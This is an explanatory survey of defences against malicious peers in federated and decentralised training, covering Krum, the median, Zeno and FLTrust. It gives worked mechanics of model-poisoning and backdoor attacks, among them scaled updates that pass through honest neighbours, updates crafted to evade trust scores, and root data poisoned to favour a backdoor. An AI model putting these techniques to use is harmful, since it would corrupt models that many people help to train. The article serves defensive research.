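# Deciding which peers to trust in decentralised training: reference data, neighbour filtering and trust weights

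## Why peers need a starting point for trust

In decentralised training, many computers that belong to different people or organisations train one machine-learning model together. Each computer trains on its own data and sends out only the results of its calculations. A hospital can help to train a diagnostic model without handing over patient records, and a volunteer with a graphics card can help to train a language model that no volunteer could train alone. Each participant sends a long list of numbers, and nothing in the list proves that honest work produced it. Some participants may have faulty hardware. Others may want the model to fail, or to fail in a way that only they can trigger. Researchers call such participants Byzantine, after the Byzantine generals problem that Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease posed in 1982. A Byzantine participant may send anything and may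 collude with others.

Participants could verify each other's results by repeating every calculation, but this would require each other's data and about as much computation as the original work. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues pointed out in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning* (2017) that this defeats the purpose of sharing the work. Honest participants therefore have to judge the numbers they receive by comparing them with something else, and the defences differ mainly in what they use for that comparison.

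Deciding which peers to trust has become a practical problem. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a language model with 72 billion parameters, trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens (pieces of text) over ordinary internet links. Participants could join and leave freely, whereas earlier runs had mostly relied on a list of approved contributors. About 20 participants took part, according to Import AI's *ImportAI 449* (2026), while a validator scored their submissions and chose which to use in each round. *Agora* (2026) reports a 40-day open run in which 330 contributor nodes, most of them consumer graphics cards, trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model alongside a small set of operator nodes. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale* estimates that such training is growing around 20-fold a year, though it considers frontier amounts of computing power unlikely this decade.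 Participants in the Covenant run had to trust the validator, but without one, each participant would have to score the others' contributions itself.

### Training with a server and without one

A model is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. A loss function measures how wrong the model's answers are on a given set of examples. The gradient of the loss has one entry for each parameter and points in the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so training repeatedly subtracts the gradient, multiplied by a small number called the learning rate, from the parameters. In practice, each step uses a small random batch of examples, so the method is called stochastic gradient descent.

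McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, spread this procedure over many devices with an algorithm they called Federated Averaging, or FedAvg. A central server sends the current model to a random selection of clients, the participants that train on their own data and report back. Each client takes several steps of gradient descent and returns the result. The server then forms the new model as a weighted average:

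w ← Σ (n_k / n) · w_k

Here w_k is the model that client k sends back, n_k is the number of examples the client holds, and n is the total number of examples held by all the clients in the average. A client can instead send its update, the vector of changes to the parameters, because adding the average update to the old model gives the same result.

Averaging the parameters of separately trained networks does not always work. McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition networks that had started from different random parameters, and the result performed badly. When the two networks started from the same parameters and then trained on different data, their average did better on the whole training set than either of them. FedAvg restores a common start in every round because the server sends everyone the same model.

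Real devices hold what their owners type and photograph, so the distribution of data differs from one client to another. Such data are called non-IID, whereas the data would be IID (independent and identically distributed) if each client held a random sample of the whole. When data are non-IID, a client's loss on its own data may be a poor guide to the loss on everyone's data.

A server has costs of its own. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *From Centralized to Decentralized Federated Learning*, list the familiar ones: it is a communication bottleneck and a single point of failure, and every client has to trust it to combine the updates correctly. The alternative is a network of peers, each of which both trains and combines what it receives. A peer exchanges models only with its neighbours, the peers to which it has a direct link. Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Byzantine-resilient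 Decentralized Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the step that each peer repeats in a general form:

x ← αx + (1 − α) · AGG(neighbours' models) − η · gradient

The peer's own model is x, and η is the learning rate. AGG is the aggregation rule, the formula the peer uses to combine the models it receives. The weight the peer gives to its own model is α, a number between 0 and 1. In some versions the peers take their training steps before exchanging models, but the mixing is the same. With plain averaging, AGG is the mean of the neighbours' models and α is 1/(n + 1), where n is the number of neighbours, so the peer's own model counts as much as each neighbour's.

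A peer could avoid all risk from its neighbours by setting α to 1 and ignoring them, but it would lose the benefit of learning from honest ones. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this benefit in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Federated Learning*. They simulated 20 peers with ten neighbours each, learning to recognise handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, and recorded the highest error among the honest peers. Peers that trained alone ended with an error of up to 0.29. With no attackers present, peers that averaged with their neighbours reached 0.10, close to the 0.09 that FedAvg achieved with a server.

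### How one malicious peer defeats averaging

Blanchard and colleagues proved in 2017 that no weighted sum of the participants' vectors tolerates even one Byzantine participant. An attacker that knows what the others will send can make the sum equal any vector U by subtracting their weighted contributions from U, dividing by its own weight and sending the result. The server could prevent this by giving the attacker a weight of zero, but it would have to know which participant is the attacker.

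An attacker can directly reach only its own neighbours, but Guo and colleagues proved that it can also manipulate the models of more distant peers. To shift a distant peer's model by a vector v, the attacker takes the model it would honestly have sent and adds a multiple of v. The multiplier is the product of (number of neighbours + 1) over every honest peer on the path, including the target.

A malicious peer M can shift the model of a target B that it isn't linked to, through an honest peer A that is linked to both. If A and B each have four neighbours, each averages five models, including its own. To shift B's model by v, M adds 5 × 5 × v = 25v to its own model. A's averaging divides this by five, so A's model moves by 5v. In the next round, A sends its model to B, whose averaging divides the shift by five again. After these two rounds, B's model has moved by v.

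The proof assumes a single path between attacker and target. If several equally short paths exist, their shifts add up and the attacker needs a smaller factor. Peers along the path are harmed more than the target, with A's model moving five times as far as B's. Distance raises the factor (a third peer with four neighbours would make it 125), but the attacker can multiply by a larger number with no extra effort. Giving more weight to one's own model also helps little. If A and B each set α to one half, the factor per peer rises from 5 to 8 and the product from 25 to 64.

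In the 2024 simulations by Fang and colleagues, four of the 20 peers were malicious. When they sent random noise, the worst error under plain averaging rose from 0.10 to 0.90, the same as guessing among ten digits. When they instead trained on some wrongly labelled digits, the error stayed at 0.10. Averaging can tolerate a moderate amount of bad training, but it does not limit the effect of arbitrarily large vectors.

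### Rules that discard what differs from the rest

A vector 25 times too long is easy to spot, and the early defences replaced the mean with rules that ignore extreme contributions. These rules were designed for a server, but a peer can apply them to its neighbours' models.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, selects one vector and drops the rest. Let n be the number of vectors and f the largest number that might be Byzantine. For each vector, Krum adds up the squared distances to the n − f − 2 vectors closest to it, then selects the vector with the smallest total. It counts only the closest vectors because two colluding attackers can defeat a rule that adds up the distances to all the others. One attacker sends a vector so remote that it drags the centre of the group away, and the other sends that displaced centre. The proof for Krum requires 2f + 2 < n, so among ten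 participants it covers at most three attackers.

The median and the trimmed mean treat each parameter separately. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018) analysed both in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*. The median rule sets each parameter to the middle of the values received. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of the largest and smallest values and averages the rest. If five participants send 0.9, 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 50 for a parameter, the ordinary mean is 10.84. The median is 1.1, as is the trimmed mean when one value is dropped from each end.

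Such rules limit the harm without removing it. Yin and colleagues showed that for strongly convex problems (those whose loss has a single, bowl-shaped minimum) no algorithm can guarantee an error below the order of

q/√n + 1/√(nm)

where q is the Byzantine fraction, m the number of machines and n now the number of examples on each machine. The second term shrinks as more machines join, but the first does not. The trimmed mean reaches this limit, and the median does too when each machine holds enough data. Both results assume that all the honest machines draw their data from one distribution and that fewer than half of the machines are Byzantine.

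### The attacks that experiments use

Experiments on these defences use a small set of standard attacks. Most are untargeted, meant to make the trained model less accurate overall. A backdoor attack instead makes the model give an answer chosen by the attacker on inputs that contain a specific trigger, such as a small logo in an image, while its answers on ordinary inputs stay the same.

- Label flipping: malicious participants change the labels of their training examples, for instance from 3 to 5, and then train as usual.
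- Feature attack: they replace the inputs of their training examples with random values and train on the result.
- Gaussian attack: they send random numbers drawn from a normal distribution in place of a trained model.
- Krum attack: they craft their vectors so that Krum selects one of the attacker's choosing.
- Trim attack: they craft their vectors to push the output of the trimmed mean or the median as far as possible from where it would otherwise have been.
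- Scaling attack: they train a backdoor into their own models and multiply the resulting updates by a large factor, so that the backdoor survives the averaging.
- "A little is enough": they shift many parameters by small amounts that stay within the normal spread of honest values.

The Krum and Trim attacks come from *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019), the first systematic study of such attacks. It treats the attack as an optimisation problem in which the attacker, given the server's aggregation rule, looks for the malicious updates that do the most damage. An attack designed with knowledge of the defence it faces is called an adaptive attack. Cao, Fang and colleagues (2020) found in *FLTrust* that the Krum attack raised the error of a digit-recognising network trained with the Krum aggregation rule from 0.10 to 0.90.

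An attack's name is a poor guide to which defences it will break. In the 2024 peer-to-peer simulations, the Krum attack left Krum at 0.10, while the much simpler Feature attack drove it to 0.90. The Krum attack also drove the trimmed mean from 0.11 to 0.82. A defence that survives two or three of these attacks may still fail badly against another.

### The circularity, and three ways out of it

With Krum, the median or the trimmed mean, a peer treats an update as suspicious because it differs from the rest, which makes sense only if most of the rest are honest. If three of the five participants in the example above sent 50 and the two honest ones sent 1.0 and 1.1, the median would be 50. A trimmed mean that drops two values from each end would also give 50, and would drop both honest values. The peer does the same arithmetic in this case and the original one, and cannot tell from the five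 numbers which case it is in. Cao and colleagues describe this difficulty as the lack of a "root of trust", meaning that from the server's point of view, every client could be malicious.

A peer is in a worse position than a server, because an honest majority in the whole network does not guarantee one among the peer's own neighbours. The malicious ratio, the fraction of a peer's neighbours that are malicious, varies from peer to peer, and each peer sees only its own part of the network. *Robust and Efficient Collaborative Learning* (2025) calls this a key technical difficulty, because using robust rules requires knowing how many attackers each honest peer might face, which is hard to determine.

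The rules also assume that honest updates resemble one another. This holds for IID data, apart from random variation, but with non-IID data an honest peer may look like an outlier merely because its examples are unusual. Simulations by Fang and colleagues show that this can matter even with no attacker present. When about 80 per cent of each peer's examples came from a single digit, Krum still matched plain averaging at 0.10, and the median was slightly worse at 0.14. When each peer held only three of the ten digits, plain averaging stayed at 0.10, but the trimmed mean rose to 0.17, Krum to 0.46 and the median to 0.56. Krum and the median did worse here than training alone had done in the milder setting. One likely reason is that only a minority of peers have knowledge of a given digit, and a rule that follows the majority discards it.

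Looser rules would let through the unusual honest updates, but also more of the malicious ones. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) observed in *A Little Is Enough* that the defences of the time expected attackers to make large changes to the parameters. An attacker who makes small changes can hide in the ordinary variation between honest participants, which grows as their datasets differ more.

When honest neighbours may be in the minority, a peer needs outside information to decide which ones to trust, because no rule can settle this by comparing the neighbours with each other. *Learning from Untrusted Data* (2016) considers a learner who can trust at most half of the data. The untrusted part may then imitate a consistent dataset of its own, and the learner cannot tell which candidate is real. The learner can still return a list of possible answers, one of which is close to the truth. Choosing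 a single answer from the list requires outside information, and a small amount of verified data can be enough.

Trust can start from three main sources. The most direct is clean data, meaning examples known to be good. Updates count for more when they agree with what a model learns from those examples. FLTrust, the method of Cao and colleagues, works this way, using a server to collect the clean examples and score the updates. The second source is the peer's own model and data. An honest peer knows that it is not lying, so it can measure its neighbours against its own results. UBAR, the method of Guo and colleagues, does this without a server. The third is a known limit on the number of attackers, which a peer can use to determine how many extreme values it must discard. LEARN relies on such a limit and has peers exchange updates repeatedly, also without a server.

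In practice the categories overlap. UBAR also requires each peer to know what share of its neighbours is honest, so it relies on a limit of the third kind as well as on the peer's own data. A peer's own data also can't fully replace a clean dataset chosen to represent the whole task, because a peer that has seen only three of the ten digits has little basis for judging a neighbour that has learned the other seven. FLTrust avoids this problem by having a trusted server choose the standard for everyone. Without the server, someone else has to supply the clean data, and the other peers need a reason to believe that the data are clean.

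## Scoring updates against clean data held by a server

A server that holds a few clean examples can test an update directly, by applying it and checking whether the loss on those examples falls. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2018), in *Zeno*, built a defence on this test. Zeno gives each gradient u a score:

score(u) = f(x) − f(x − ηu) − λ‖u‖²

Here x is the current model, η is the learning rate, f is the loss on a small batch of the server's examples, and ‖u‖ is the length of u. The first two terms measure how far the loss falls. The last term, with a small constant λ, penalises long gradients, which do more damage when the test is wrong. The server drops the b gradients with the lowest scores and averages the rest. It draws its batch only after the gradients arrive, so a client cannot tailor its gradient to those examples. In simulations with 20 clients classifying small colour photographs from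 the CIFAR-10 dataset, Zeno kept learning with 12 faulty clients that sent reversed gradients, while plain averaging, the median and Krum all failed. A batch of four examples was enough. Zeno needs at least one honest client, and the server must know an upper limit on the number of faulty ones to set b.

*Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* added a similar test to existing aggregation rules in 2019. For each client, the server runs the rule once with that client's model and once without it, and compares the loss of the two results on 100 clean examples. It then removes the models that raise the loss most, again up to a known limit. Under the attack designed for the trimmed mean, the test reduced that rule's error on handwritten digits from 0.23 to 0.12, the same as without an attack. With Krum, it only reduced the error from 0.72 to 0.58, compared with 0.14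 without an attack. This is probably because the colluding clients send similar models, so when the server leaves one out, Krum selects another and the loss hardly changes.

Both methods require a limit on the number of attackers, and both evaluate the model at least once for every client. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019), in *Zeno++*, avoided both requirements. They were working on asynchronous training, in which the server applies each gradient as soon as it arrives and so has no others to compare it with. The Zeno++ server computes a gradient v on its own examples, rescales the incoming gradient to the length of v, and accepts it if the inner product of the two is large enough. An inner product equals the two lengths multiplied by the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The cosine is 1 when they point the same way, 0 at a right angle and −1 when they are opposed. Because the two lengths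 are now equal, the test comes down to a minimum cosine:

cosine ≥ λ/η − ε/‖v‖²

The constant ε loosens the test. In the experiments λ/η was 0.02, so the server accepted roughly those gradients less than 90 degrees from its own. When eight of the ten clients reversed their gradients and multiplied them by ten, training slowed but still made progress. However, the server also rejected about half of the honest gradients.

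### One round of FLTrust

FLTrust, which Cao and colleagues published the following year, also rescales updates and compares their directions with the server's. It uses the cosine to weight each update instead of accepting or rejecting it. The organisation running the server collects and labels the server's examples itself, and these are called the root dataset. About 100 examples are enough in the experiments. Cao and colleagues mention that Google had its employees type on its Gboard keyboard to create clean data for next-word prediction.

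Each round has five steps.

1. The server sends the current model w to the clients.
2. Each client i trains on its own data and returns its update g_i. The server trains the same model on the root dataset for the same number of steps and obtains its own update, g0.
3. The server gives each client a trust score, which is the cosine between the client's update and g0, or zero if the cosine is negative: TS_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g0)).
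4. The server rescales every client's update to the length of g0: ḡ_i = (‖g0‖ / ‖g_i‖) · g_i.
5. The server takes the weighted average g = Σ TS_i · ḡ_i / Σ TS_i and updates the model: w ← w + ηg.

The server does not need to know how many clients are malicious. It also ignores the size of each client's dataset, so a client gains nothing by exaggerating how many examples it holds. If every score is zero, the average in step 5 divides zero by zero. In that case, the server in *Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) applies g0. Otherwise g0, the server's own update, affects the result only through the scores and the lengths, and is not included in the average.

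Steps 3 to 5 are simple arithmetic. Peers could do them together using secure computation, as *Robust and Actively Secure Serverless Collaborative Learning* (2023) proposes, but they would first have to agree on a g0.

### A worked example

Suppose the model has two parameters and the server's own update is g0 = (1, 0). An honest client and two hostile ones send updates.

| Client | Update | Length | Cosine with g0 | Trust score | Rescaled update |
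|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | (0.8, 0.6) | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | (0.8, 0.6) |
| Hostile A | (−3, 0) | 3 | −1 | 0 | (−1, 0) |
| Hostile B | (6, −8) | 10 | 0.6 | 0.6 | (0.6, −0.8) |

The weighted average is

[0.8 × (0.8, 0.6) + 0.6 × (0.6, −0.8)] / 1.4 = (1, 0) / 1.4 ≈ (0.71, 0)

A plain average of the three updates would have been (1.27, −2.47), which mostly follows B.

A tried to push the model backwards and has no influence. B cannot reverse the server's direction, because every update with a positive score has a positive component along g0, and so does their weighted average. The average is also never longer than g0. However, B has erased the honest client's contribution to the second parameter, so the model moves only in the direction that the root dataset alone would have given. The honest client had learned from its data that this parameter should rise, which could not be learned from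 the root dataset.

More attackers can do more damage. If another hostile client sends a copy of (6, −8), the result becomes (0.68, −0.24), and the second parameter now moves the wrong way. Each attacker faces a trade-off between direction and weight. An update parallel to g0 has full weight but no sideways push, and as it turns towards a right angle, its sideways push grows while its score falls to zero. The product of score and sideways push is greatest at 45 degrees, where it equals 0.5. B's update is close to this, at 0.48.

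### Removing one step at a time

Cao and colleagues removed parts of the method to test what each one contributes. They used MNIST digits divided unevenly among 100 clients, 20 of them malicious. The complete method had an error of 0.05 without an attack and at most 0.06 under the attacks they tried.

Allowing negative scores raised the error rate to 0.28 without any attack and to at least 0.90 with one. The example suggests why. With a score of −1, A's update would be reversed and added to the sum as (1, 0), and the sum of the scores would fall from 1.4 to 0.4. The result would be (5, 0), a step in the right direction but five times as long as the server's. If the positive and negative scores nearly cancel, the step can have almost any length.

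Without rescaling, the error stayed between 0.05 and 0.08 in most tests but reached 0.94 under the scaling attack, which relies on very long updates. In the example, B's update would keep its length of 10 and move the result to about (3.03, −3.09).

Rescaling also lengthens short updates. Cao and colleagues argue that short updates come more often from honest clients, so lengthening them reduces the influence of malicious ones. The lengthening seems to matter little, because a version that only shortened long updates had an error of 0.06 throughout.

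The clients' updates matter much more than the server's own data. A server that trained only on the 100 root examples ended with an error of 0.21, about four times that of FLTrust, which used the clients' updates even though a fifth of the clients were malicious.

The oddest result came from including g0 in the average with a trust score of 1. The error was 0.07 without an attack but 0.94 under an adaptive attack. Cao and colleagues attribute this to the full score, which gives a small root dataset too much weight compared with the honest clients. That fits the small rise without an attack but hardly accounts for 0.94. In the worked example, adding g0 would change the result from (0.71, 0) to (0.83, 0), which is closer to the server's own step.

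### What the convergence theorem establishes

Cao and colleagues also give a theorem that limits the distance between the trained model and the best possible model, w*, for any number of malicious clients. With probability at least 1 − δ, the distance after t rounds satisfies

‖w_t − w*‖ ≤ r^t · ‖w_0 − w*‖ + 12ηΔ / (1 − r)

where

r = √(1 − μ²/(4L²)) + 2ηL + 24ηΔ′

Δ = σ · √(2/|D0|) · √(d log 6 + log(3/δ))

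The curvature of the loss is at least μ and at most L. The root dataset has |D0| examples, the model has d parameters, and σ reflects how much gradients vary between examples. Δ′ is similar to Δ and also shrinks as the root dataset grows. If r is less than 1, the first term shrinks towards zero over many rounds, leaving the second as a permanent error.

The permanent error shrinks with the size of the root dataset and grows with the number of parameters. For a given r, halving the error takes four times as many root examples. The digit-recognition network in the experiments has more than 100,000 parameters, so with 100 root examples Δ is at least 60 times σ. The bound is therefore too loose to give a useful prediction for such a network.

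The theorem has three main assumptions:

- The loss is strongly convex, with a single, bowl-shaped minimum. Neural networks do not have such a loss. Among the models that Cao and colleagues trained, only a logistic regression (a much simpler classifier) has a convex loss at all.
- Each client takes one training step per round. The experiments keep to this, but FedAvg saves communication by having clients take several.
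- The root dataset and every client's data come from one distribution. Most of the experiments deliberately break this assumption. *Secure and Fault Tolerant Decentralized Learning* (2020) points it out and adapts the proof to non-IID clients, for a different method that judges each client by a separate criterion.

Even where all three assumptions hold, the proof has a gap. The bound is useful only if r is less than 1, but the proof sets the learning rate η to μ/(2L²), which makes 2ηL equal to μ/L. If μ/L is 0.1, the square root is about 0.999 and r is at least 1.09, so the bound grows by about a tenth every round instead of shrinking. Since μ cannot exceed L, the same calculation gives an r above 1 for every possible loss. Changing the learning rate does not help, because 2ηL always adds more to r than any choice of η can remove.

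An attacker that controls every client can exploit this gap. Suppose the loss is a round bowl with a curvature of 1, and the root dataset gives the exact gradient. Every client sends an update at almost a right angle to g0, close enough to earn a tiny positive score. The server divides by the sum of the scores, so the weights still sum to 1 however small the scores are. The model moves sideways around the bowl and drifts outwards. With a learning rate of 0.1, this happens whenever the cosine is below 0.05. FLTrust therefore cannot guarantee convergence against an arbitrary number of malicious clients, even in this simple case. Honest clients would prevent the drift if their scores were high enough to outweigh the others, but the theorem includes neither their number nor their data. The theorem also doesn't explain why using client updates reduced the error from 0.21 to 0.05.

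A minimum cosine, as in Zeno++, rules out these near-perpendicular updates. Xie and colleagues proved a convergence result for Zeno++ that holds even for non-convex losses, provided the server's examples resemble the training data. The result counts only accepted gradients, so it does not limit how many the server may have to reject in between. *High Dimensional Distributed Gradient Descent with Arbitrary Number of Byzantine Attackers* (2023) instead uses the server's clean examples to estimate the mean gradient when a large fraction of the machines are Byzantine.

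### The experiments of 2020

The evidence for FLTrust is therefore mainly experimental. Cao and colleagues used six datasets: an IID and a non-IID version of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10, HAR (smartphone sensor readings of activities such as walking and sitting) and CH-MNIST (images of tissue from patients with colorectal cancer). HAR has 30 clients, each a real person. For the other datasets, they divided the data among 40 or 100 simulated clients. By default, 20 per cent of the clients were malicious and the root dataset had 100 examples.

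The adaptive attack is the hardest test. The attacker knows g0 and every honest update, and tries to push the combined update as far as possible against the direction it would otherwise have taken. Since FLTrust rescales every update, only the directions of the malicious updates matter. The attacker starts with the vectors of the Trim attack, then changes each one slightly in a random direction, measures how the damage changes, and adjusts the vector accordingly.

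The table gives the share of test examples the model got wrong. The last column gives the fraction of malicious clients at which FLTrust, under adaptive attack, still had an error similar to FedAvg's without an attack.

| Dataset | Clients | FedAvg, no attack | FLTrust, no attack | FLTrust, adaptive attack | Malicious fraction tolerated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 100 | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.04 | over 60% |
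| MNIST, non-IID | 100 | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.06 | over 40% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 100 | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.14 | up to 60% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.20 | up to 60% |
| HAR | 30 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 | up to 40% |
| CH-MNIST | 40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.13 | over 40% |

The older rules did much worse than FLTrust, although Cao and colleagues gave Krum and the trimmed mean the exact number of malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, the Trim attack raised the median's error to 0.75 and the trimmed mean's to 0.72, while FLTrust's stayed at 0.20. Krum's error was 0.54 on that dataset even without an attack. The backdoor in the scaling attack worked on 96 per cent of the targeted CIFAR-10 images under both the median and the trimmed mean, and on 2 per cent under FLTrust.

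Cao and colleagues report that, on non-IID MNIST, FLTrust withstands up to 90 per cent malicious clients under both the existing attacks and the adaptive one. Yet they also give the figure as "over 40%" for the adaptive attack on the same dataset. The two statements are compatible only if "over 40%" is a very cautious description of 90 per cent. Their summary of the adaptive results gives a range of 40 to 60 per cent, which is safer to rely on. Even this is well beyond Krum or the trimmed mean, which cannot work once half of the clients are malicious.

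Two features of the set-up favoured FLTrust. First, Cao and colleagues drew the root dataset at random from the clients' own clean data, so it represented the whole task almost perfectly. An organisation that collects its own examples may get a less representative set, and Cao and colleagues found that strongly skewed root data weaken the defence. Second, the adaptive attack used a fairly crude search. It adjusted each malicious update only 100 times, each time along one random direction in a space with more than 100,000 dimensions for the digit network. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that stronger attacks may exist.

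### Later tests

Later results are mixed. *ATR-Bench* (2025) reports that FLTrust reached only 11.35 per cent accuracy on MNIST in several attacked settings, whereas Cao and colleagues measured at least 94 per cent under attack in their main tests. A model that answered "1" for every test image would score exactly 11.35 per cent, so training had probably collapsed. Differences in set-up may explain some of the disagreement. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) complain in *SoK* that researchers usually test defences in isolation, against few attacks and with inconsistent settings.

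Perifanis and Pavlidis recorded the trust scores in an experiment with ten clients that had non-IID data. The clients started with an image model that could already recognise ten kinds of simple drawing, and trained only its last layer, which has 12,810 parameters. The server kept 1,000 drawings from the earlier training as its root dataset. The malicious clients added a small white mark to a fifth of their training drawings, none of them doughnuts, and labelled these as doughnuts so that the model would learn to call any marked drawing a doughnut.

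With half of the clients malicious, the backdoor worked on 31.3 per cent of marked drawings under FedAvg and on 4.0 per cent under FLTrust. Accuracy on ordinary drawings was about 97.5 per cent with FLTrust, almost the same as without an attack. The defence added only about 6 per cent to the running time. However, FLTrust slowed the attack without stopping it, as the backdoor's success rate was still rising when training ended after 50 rounds, from 3.0 to 4.0 per cent over the last ten.

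No client received a trust score of zero in any round. On average, honest clients scored between 0.38 and 0.43 and malicious ones between 0.16 and 0.29. Most of a malicious client's drawings were clean, so most of its update was useful and agreed with g0. When half the clients were malicious, their share of the total weight fell from 50 per cent under FedAvg to 27 per cent. Perifanis and Pavlidis conclude that rescaling must also have helped, because the backdoor's success fell by much more than the attackers' weight.

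Honest clients' scores are also low. An update with a cosine of 0.4 has a component at right angles to g0 that is 92 per cent as long as the update. The trust score is the same whether that component contains useful knowledge or a backdoor, so the server has to rely on honest clients to outweigh malicious ones in that component. When all ten clients were malicious, the backdoor worked on 50 per cent of marked drawings, compared with 55 per cent under FedAvg. These clients only poisoned their data and otherwise followed the rules. Perifanis and Pavlidis did not test attackers that choose their updates based on g0.

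## When the reference data is skewed, poisoned or matched by the attacker

FLTrust uses the server's own update, g0, to calculate the scores and set the length of every step. For the root dataset to be "clean" enough for this, it needs correct labels, a mix of examples that resembles the clients' data as a whole, and enough examples to give a steady direction. Even a dataset that meets all three requirements is of little use if attackers can earn good scores with harmful updates. Researchers have tested the mix of examples and the resistance to attack in some detail, but they have tested the effects of label errors and the number of examples much less.

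### A root dataset dominated by one class

Cao and colleagues tested skewed root data by drawing a growing share of the 100 root examples from a single class (for MNIST, the digit 1) and the rest at random from the other classes. As in their main tests, a fifth of the clients were malicious. The table gives the error under the adaptive attack for several values of the single-class share. The last column gives the error with no attack at a share of 0.8.

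| Dataset | Representative mix | Share 0.4 | Share 0.6 | Share 0.8 | Share 0.8, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, IID | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.12 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| MNIST, non-IID | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.14 | 0.16 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.16 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| HAR | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.07 |
| CH-MNIST | 0.13 | 0.14 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.13 |

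A moderate skew does little harm. On non-IID MNIST, the error stayed at or below 0.08 under every attack up to a share of 0.4. CIFAR-10 was affected first, and training on it failed at a share of 0.8 even without an attacker. The other datasets are more worrying in one respect, because their accuracy without an attack hardly changed. On IID MNIST, an organisation testing with only honest clients would have measured an error of 0.05 at a share of 0.8, with no sign that an attack could raise it to 0.90.

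The same experiment casts doubt on whether the adaptive attack is the worst case. On IID MNIST at a share of 0.6, the adaptive attack produced an error of 0.12. The older Krum attack, which targets a different rule, produced an error of 0.89, the same as a model that labels every image "1".

A simplified calculation shows how a skewed standard penalises honest clients. Suppose that the examples of each digit push the model in a direction of their own, at right angles to the others and equally hard. The cosine between a client's update and g0 then depends only on the two mixes of digits:

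cosine = Σ p_c q_c / (‖p‖ · ‖q‖)

Here p_c is the share of digit c in the root dataset and q_c is its share in the client's data. In the non-IID MNIST experiment, about half of each client's examples came from one digit and the rest were spread over the other nine. With a balanced root dataset, every honest client would score 0.60. If 80 per cent of the root examples were 1s, honest clients whose main digit was 1 would score 0.97 and the other honest clients would score 0.15.

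An attacker that knows g0 can choose its own score. If it sends an update at 45 degrees to g0, it scores 0.71 whatever the root dataset contains. With 80 honest clients and 20 such attackers, the attackers would hold 23 per cent of the total weight under the balanced root dataset and 43 per cent under the skewed one. Real classifiers probably behave worse than this, because an example of a 1 teaches the model to raise its score for 1 and lower its scores for the other digits. A client that holds only 7s may therefore send an update whose cosine with g0 is negative, and FLTrust ignores such updates.

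The skew also affects the length of the steps. If the root dataset contains only 1s, a model that always answers "1" has almost no loss on it, so the server's update becomes very short and FLTrust shrinks every honest update to the same length. This may partly explain why training without attackers ended with an error of 0.80 on non-IID MNIST and 0.90 on Fashion-MNIST when the whole root dataset came from one class.

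In *XFED*, Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) found a smaller but substantial effect on Purchase-100, a dataset that sorts shoppers into 100 types by what they buy. When they raised the share of one class from 0.1 to 0.7, FLTrust's accuracy fell from 73.91 to 61.9 per cent. They still recommend FLTrust wherever an organisation can collect a small trusted dataset. Where it can't, and fewer than 20 per cent of the clients are malicious, they suggest Multi-Krum, which averages several of the vectors that Krum ranks best.

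A server cannot see the clients' data, so it cannot directly check whether its reference data has the same mix of classes. It could ask clients how many examples of each class they hold, but malicious clients could lie.

### How many examples are enough

On non-IID MNIST, Cao and colleagues varied the size of the root dataset from 50 to 500 examples. Increasing it beyond the usual 100, or about ten per digit, improved results only slightly.

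Purchase-100 is a harder case because a root dataset of 100 examples has only one per class on average. Even so, Mouri and colleagues measured 73.97 per cent accuracy for FLTrust with a root dataset of that size and no attack, almost the same as FedAvg's 74.82 per cent. In *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), a different group from the one behind Zeno, found that FLTrust did much worse than FedAvg on the same data, with an error of 21.45 per cent against 8.67 per cent when there was no attack. Under Min-Max, an older attack that keeps malicious updates within the spread of the honest ones, FLTrust's error rose to 65.16 per cent.

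The amount of data per client may explain the difference. Mouri and colleagues had 100 clients with 1,578 examples each, while Xie and colleagues had 1,200 clients with 150 each. The honest updates in Xie and colleagues' experiments were therefore noisier and probably agreed less with g0. A small root dataset may also be a handicap only when the model is already good, and in Mouri and colleagues' experiments even FedAvg got a quarter of the answers wrong. The figure of 100 examples comes from tasks with ten classes or fewer and may not hold for tasks with more.

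### Wrong labels and planted examples

Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may not withstand a poisoned root dataset. Someone could plant bad examples on the internet for the organisation to collect, or an insider could tamper with the data. They point out that the dataset is small enough for an organisation's own employees to produce and label, which avoids collecting planted examples but doesn't stop an insider. They also suggest dividing the root dataset into parts with different levels of trust and giving the more trusted parts more influence, but they did not build such a system.

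They did not measure how much poisoning it takes to defeat the method either. The later attacks described below don't show this, because none of them tampers with the server or its data.

A rough calculation suggests that poisoning a small share of the root data could be enough. Suppose that 10 of the 100 root examples carry a backdoor trigger and a false label. Late in training, the model already handles the 90 genuine examples well, so their gradients are short. Suppose also that each planted example has a gradient ten times as long, at right angles to the genuine ones. The planted examples then contribute 10 × 10 = 100 to g0, and the genuine ones contribute 90. An update that served only the backdoor would have a cosine of 0.74 with g0, compared with 0.67 for an update that served only the real task. The server would therefore trust the attacker more than an honest client, even though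 90% of the root examples were genuine.

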